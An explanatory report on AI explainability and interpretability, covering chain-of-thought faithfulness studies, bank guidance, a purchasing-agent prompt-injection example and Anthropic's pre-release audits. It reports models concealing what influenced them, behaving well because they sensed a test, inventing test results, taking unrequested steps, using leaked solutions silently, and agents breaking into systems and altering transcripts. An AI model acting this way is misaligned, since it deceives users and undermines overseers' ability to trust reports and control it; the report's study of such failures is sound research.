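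Researchers can test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would say so. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic ran such an experiment on reasoning models, which generate a chain of thought before they answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently failed to mention what had influenced them. For some types of hint, they mentioned it as little as 25% of the time.

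In March 2026, *Lie to Me* (2026) compared what models wrote in their chain of thought with what they wrote in the answer. The difference was extreme for three models:

| Model | Chain of thought mentioned the hint | Answer mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

When a company uses one of these models, the short reason an employee sees in the final message could be much less informative than the chain of thought generated before it. The company should therefore keep the chain of thought, if its vendor supplies it, as well as the final message.

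The figures also depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* counted 69.7% of responses as faithful overall when it used a language model as the judge, and 82.6% when it used another automated method. For hints that tested whether models defer to the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A buyer who receives a single faithfulness score from a vendor should ask how the vendor calculated it and whether people checked a sample.

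Across all the model families, hints that applied social pressure produced less faithful accounts than hints that involved breaking rules. This could matter to the purchasing firm, because a supplier's request to "please pay in full" is a mild form of social pressure. But the models in the table are older and less capable than the best ones companies could use by December 2026. Newer models may do better or worse, so the firm needs to test the one it uses, preferably on invoices.

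A chain of thought can mislead even if it mentions every relevant fact. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research that measured models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning. The purchasing agent could write a paragraph weighing the order against the delivery record after the model had, in effect, already decided to pay.

Stated reasons are still useful for finding problems. If the chain of thought mentions the supplier's note, the firm knows what to remove in its next test. But the note may have influenced the agent even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

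### The banking industry's proposal for generative AI

US guidance on validating bank models excludes generative and agentic AI, but in March 2026 an industry body, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, released a paper on explainability that focuses on generative AI. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the paper came from a group of financial executives, regulators and others. The Treasury Department has described explainability as one of the group's priorities.

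According to a summary by Wolf & Company, a consultancy that sells AI services, the paper's central distinction is between interpretability, a technical understanding of how a model works, and explainability, a justification of its outputs that makes sense to the business. The paper recommends achieving explainability through governance, documentation of training data, prompt controls, tests of unusual cases and bias, and monitoring for changes in behaviour.

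The distinction is useful because a bank can justify an output without understanding billions of numerical weights. But a justification can be sound even if it played no part in the decision. Suppose the bakery had received all 400 sacks. The order and the delivery record would justify paying $9,600, even if the agent had paid only because the supplier's note asked it to. The justification would show that this payment was right, but the agent might still pay the next supplier who writes a similar note and delivers nothing.

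Regulators also define explainability differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that US agencies have defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and that a UK regulator defines it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Both definitions concern how the model works, so if a bank offers only a business justification, its regulator may not consider that an explanation.

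The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) represent large US and foreign banks. In a July letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, they wrote that effective oversight of large language models may depend more on reviewing outcomes, monitoring and controlling each use than on full transparency about a model's inner workings. According to the letter, banks often rely on standard testing, observation and analysis of outcomes for an agent with a narrow task. For a more autonomous agent, they keep a more detailed record of how it reached its decisions, and specify where it may act alone, when a person must sign off and how to shut it down. Some banks give each agent its own identity and permissions, which keeps it from inheriting its creator's access.

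The two groups have an interest in light regulation and warn against blanket explainability requirements. They also report that banks have found AI agents more accurate than people at overseeing other agents in some contexts, but give no figures. A second agent would be a poor check on the purchasing agent if it used the same model and read the same note, because the note could influence both.

In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Michael Hsu, who led the OCC until February 2025, argues that regulators should ask whether a bank can see enough to diagnose and fix a failure, rather than whether it can interpret the model. He suggests, among other things, replacing a single broad request with a chain of smaller ones. Instead of asking a model whether a transaction is suspicious, a bank would ask it to summarise the transaction, check a list of warning signs, propose innocent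 and criminal explanations, and so on. Each step would produce an output that someone can verify.

The purchasing firm could divide its agent's task in the same way. The model would extract the quantities from the documents, and ordinary software would multiply the 300 sacks received by $24 and block any payment above $7,200. If a payment were still wrong, staff could see which step had failed.

Hsu acknowledges that traces can be incomplete, and that chains of prompts can break down at scale and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a document acts as an instruction to the model. The supplier's note may have worked this way. A firm also can't fix failures it doesn't know about, and a supplier overpaid by $2,400 has little reason to report it. Hsu's approach therefore needs regular checks of payments that nobody has questioned.

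### Is a complete trace enough?

Before a firm approves an agent, it has no record of the agent's real work. It needs to know what the agent is allowed to do and how often it fails. The framework the OCC gave its bank examiners in November is useful even for firms that aren't banks. As Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, who can start it, which systems it can use, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it.

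The firm could then test the agent on 200 old invoices, including 40 where it has added errors such as short deliveries, duplicate bills and changed bank details. Suppose the agent wrongly pays six of the 40, and the traces show that five of those six carried a note from the supplier. The firm can use the traces to work out what to fix, but it should base its decision to approve the agent on the number and cost of the wrong payments.

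It also matters whether an action can be reversed, which is one of the factors in the OCC's framework. A firm can usually recover an overpayment from a regular supplier, but may never recover money sent to a fraudster's account. It would make sense to require a person's approval before any payment to new bank details, and to let the agent make small payments to known suppliers while someone monitors the payments.

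A trace is much closer to sufficient for an audit. An auditor can use it to establish which records the agent consulted, whose permissions it used and whether the payment broke a rule. But the auditor can't tell from the traces alone whether they are complete. If the bank statement shows 1,204 payments and the traces cover only 1,201, the three payments without traces need investigating. The auditor also has to compare the delivery records with evidence from outside the system, such as signed delivery notes, because a trace will repeat any error in those records. Nobody can read thousands of traces, so the firm should have software flag each payment that exceeds the value of the goods received, and ask people to examine those payments and a random sample of the rest.

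The bakery needs a different explanation, because its owner would struggle to read a technical trace, which might also contain other customers' data. A useful reply would be: "We paid for 400 sacks of flour, although your delivery record showed 300. We have returned $2,400 to your account." The owner can check this against the delivery note and doesn't need to know why the model responded to the supplier's message, but the firm does, because the same error could affect other customers.

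A complaint can also show that the record is wrong. Suppose the agent had paid for only 300 sacks because a clerk mistyped the number delivered, and the supplier stopped serving the bakery over the unpaid balance. Every step in the trace would look correct. The bakery would need a way to correct the figure and someone with the authority to pay the rest.

Colorado will require such remedies for some automated decisions from 1 January 2027. According to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, companies that use automated technology to make consequential decisions about people will have to keep records and provide disclosures after an adverse outcome. People will be able to correct their data and request meaningful human review. A flour bill probably falls outside the law, but the purchasing firm could offer the same remedies voluntarily. Its reviewer should start with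 the delivery note and a call to the bakery rather than the agent's stated reason, which could make a wrong payment look correct.

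## Anthropic: using interpretability to assess its own models

Unlike the purchasing firm in the flour example, the company that trained the model could examine the inside of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began using evidence from the models' internal activity in its pre-release tests in 2025. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe how it tested each model. A model may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested, and its outputs may not reveal this, so the people who approve a release especially need evidence from inside the model.

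### Finding, tracing and translating internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers try to break these lists down into features, recurring patterns that correspond to something a person can name. One tool for this, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of features:

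x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each f is a feature and each a is its strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one word, so a researcher has only a few features to examine. If a feature is strong in obviously staged emails and absent from ordinary ones, the researcher might label it "fake scenario".

That label is a guess until researchers test it, usually by changing the feature's activity, for instance by setting its strength to zero, and letting the model continue. If the model's output no longer includes remarks that a scenario looks fake, the feature probably contributed to those remarks. Researchers should also try removing unrelated features of similar strength, because any large change can disrupt a model.

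The sum only approximates the real activation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that when researchers replaced the activation at a single layer with the sum, the model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features had clearly left out information that was important for the model's predictions.

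Features show what is present in a model but not how the model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

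*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that turns activations into sentences. It trains one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair scores better the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals. Given an activation from the purchasing agent at the moment it approved the payment, the first copy might write, "the supplier's note explains the missing sacks".

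The training rewards descriptions for how accurately the activation can be rebuilt from them, not for being true, so a description can include a false detail that doesn't affect the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested. They also checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Another possible check is to edit a description, turn the edited version back into an activation and put that into the model. If the edited text said "100 sacks are missing" and the agent then withheld the payment, the original description would be much more credible.

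### What Anthropic found before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its first to include tests of this kind. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers showed the model staged emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, and found that features related to fake or test-like situations were active. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It had therefore behaved well in the original tests partly because it was being tested. Even with the features suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

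This is probably the best-supported finding in the system cards, because the researchers changed the activity and observed the effect. It also gives a rough idea of how much the ordinary tests had overrated the model.

Anthropic used text translation in its pre-release audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model's activity indicated a test but its output didn't mention one. For Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, it estimated how common this was. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's card, internal activity pointed to a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Counted by individual turns in the conversations, the figures were:

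| Signs that the model had recognised a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In its internal activity only | 6.5% |
| In its output only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the outputs would have found signs of awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed another 6.5%.

By September 2026 Claude was doing much of the searching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes an investigator built on Claude. It compared transcripts with translations of the activity behind them and looked for discrepancies. Claude grouped its findings into patterns, which people then reviewed. The card lists ten, including these five:

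| What the model did | What the translated activity suggested |
|---|---|
| Left a caveat out of its answer | The caveat mattered |
| Complied with a request it should have refused | The situation was a fake one, meant to test whether it would refuse |
| Reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action | It had settled on the action before it started reasoning |
| Took a consequential step that the user hadn't requested | The user had approved it |
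| Reported results from test runs of a computer game | It had never run the game |

Anthropic concluded that the ten were consistent with what it had seen in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

In the last case, the model had no tool for running code, so anyone reading the transcript could tell that the results were invented. According to the translation, the model's activity also represented them as invented, which would rule out an honest mistake. But the translator is a language model and could have produced a plausible guess. The card doesn't describe any experiment in which researchers altered the activity to check the translation.

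Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, so they don't show how often the released version did these things. The investigator also looked at transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it had little chance of finding a fault that didn't show in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic released its latest model on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's card gives rates for a whole set of audit transcripts, which is an improvement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of those transcripts, the translated activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The rate was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview came from a different measure, so it isn't comparable.

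cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one. If the model wrote slightly more careful code in 43% of cases because it had recognised a test, the audit is still a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If it refrained from sabotage in those cases for the same reason, the audit is nearly worthless. Anthropic could find out by repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on these transcripts and publishing the results with and without the relevant activity.

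### Did the findings affect the release decisions?

The interpretability findings had no visible effect on the decision to release Sonnet 4.5. According to the system card's abstract, the testing described in the card informed the release, but the section on the decision covers only what the model could do, such as helping to make weapons or carrying out AI research. On those grounds, Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, the same protections it required for its most capable earlier model.

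The evidence of an effect is stronger for Mythos Preview. Anthropic believed it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model’s edge-case behavior" partly because it considered the 29% figure low enough, so an internal measurement contributed to its confidence in its tests. It is less clear what Anthropic would have done if the figure had been 60%.

With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to anything it had found inside the model.

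Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such findings can inform a decision. One of its main claims is that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons, including the alignment assessment, which draws partly on the interpretability work. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. An interpretability finding can therefore strengthen or weaken one part of a larger argument, but none of these documents describes a finding that delayed a release or changed its terms.

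Even a correct finding may not prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing. The company blames failures of operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but this had not led to sufficient precautions.

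### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team started with a more ambitious goal. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the team publishes its research, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally" and that the team is trying to change this. For years, the team tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact.

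On 3 December 2026, the team explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) why its priorities had shifted. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activity into text was turning out to be practical. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned activity that they don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

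This is partly because models' writing is becoming a less reliable guide to their computation. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The gap between the reasons models give and the actual causes of their behaviour, already a problem for companies that use agents, may therefore be growing.

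Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on models in everyday use on translation tools. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and using them as a secondary one seems right. A reviewer loses only a few minutes when a monitor flags a harmless conversation, and limits on the model's permissions may still contain the damage if it misses a harmful one. A translation that is good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read can still be inadequate for showing that a model is safe to release, because no further safeguard would catch a mistake in that decision.

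The change of priorities also has a drawback. Tools that find some faults can be useful, but they can't show that a model has no hidden faults, which a complete account of the model could in principle have done.

### Google DeepMind's decision about sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had come to a similar view by March 2025, when it published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that weren't in the training data. Detectors built from the features of sparse autoencoders, one of the team's main methods, generalised worse than a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum that researchers fit directly to the activations. As a result, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

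In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Neel Nanda's team was making a broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's work had influenced the team. Nanda gave the Sonnet 4.5 audit as his first example in a talk published as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

DeepMind could give up on features and still praise an audit that relied on them because the two tasks were different. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so a company that already has thousands of harmful requests should probably train one. Features can also reveal something that nobody thought to label, which is more useful in an audit. A developer therefore has to judge a method on the intended task and compare it with the simplest alternative.

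Some later methods have been tested this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI investigators a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and asked them to find what was wrong. Investigators with text translation did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the problem. Because the researchers knew the right answer, this result is better evidence than a translation that merely sounds convincing.

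The tools are also changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original averaged measurements from many positions in a text with equal weight, although some were mostly noise. The new version discards most of the noisy measurements and finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. A developer that relied on the older lens for a release decision would have reason to repeat the analysis.

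In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata thinks researchers gave up on fuller understanding too soon. Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this to weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged.

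Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, a complete explanation may be closer than Anthropic and DeepMind now assume. But even if every neuron had a clear meaning, someone would still have to explain how billions of them combine to produce one decision.

### What a partial explanation is worth

Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but he adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). A failure to find misalignment is stronger evidence against it if the method catches more faults.

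Suppose developers audit 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious hidden fault. The audit flags half of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit raises the alarm | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Audit finds nothing | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 53%, which is enough reason to delay a release. A clean result lowers it only to 5.5%. If the audit caught 90 of the 100 faulty models, a clean result would be much more reassuring, because it would lower the probability to about 1.2%.

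To estimate what share of faults it would catch, a developer can plant faults in copies of a model, as in the experiment with deliberately misaligned models. But the estimate may be too high, because faults that arise on their own in training could be harder to find than planted ones.

Partial evidence is particularly valuable when the other evidence is unreliable. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to edit these transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity, and by the time of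 the investigation even OpenAI's researchers could no longer query the model.

A record of that activity might have helped the investigators find out where the transcripts were false. But Henry, who builds interpretability tools, quotes OpenAI's finding that its ordinary monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. A company should therefore make sure its simple checks are working before it spends heavily on difficult ones. It should also keep a usable copy of any model involved in an incident so that investigators can examine it later.

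### A developer judging its own evidence

Independence matters as much here as it does in bank validation, because Anthropic trains the model and earns money from it, but also builds most of the tools for examining it, chooses the transcripts and decides whether the results are worrying. It could lose customers if a model is delayed. Even honest assessors could easily interpret an ambiguous finding, such as "awareness of wrongdoing", in the company's favour.

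Using Claude as the investigator may also introduce bias. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when told that the transcript came from Claude. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but it could be larger when the task is to interpret internal activity.

To its credit, Anthropic publishes results that make its models look bad. In coding tests where the solution had leaked, for example, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Outsiders can run similar tests on the model, but they can't repeat the internal tests, which require access to its activations. They can at least check the translation method, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained translators for several open models.

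Outside reviewers have so far worked mostly from what Anthropic publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre at Simula, compares that system card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are and doesn't evaluate the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that the company collects a lot of data and then judges by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, though he disputes one about automated AI research.

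Anthropic says outside evaluators' results contribute to its launch decisions, and in August it said it planned an independent review of its security incidents with METR. For interpretability, it could give an outside team access to a model's activations before release and let the team choose the transcripts. The team could also plant faults in some copies of the model without telling Anthropic's auditors which ones. Both sides would agree beforehand how many faults the auditors must find before a clean result counts in favour of release, and what rate of hidden test awareness would be too high.
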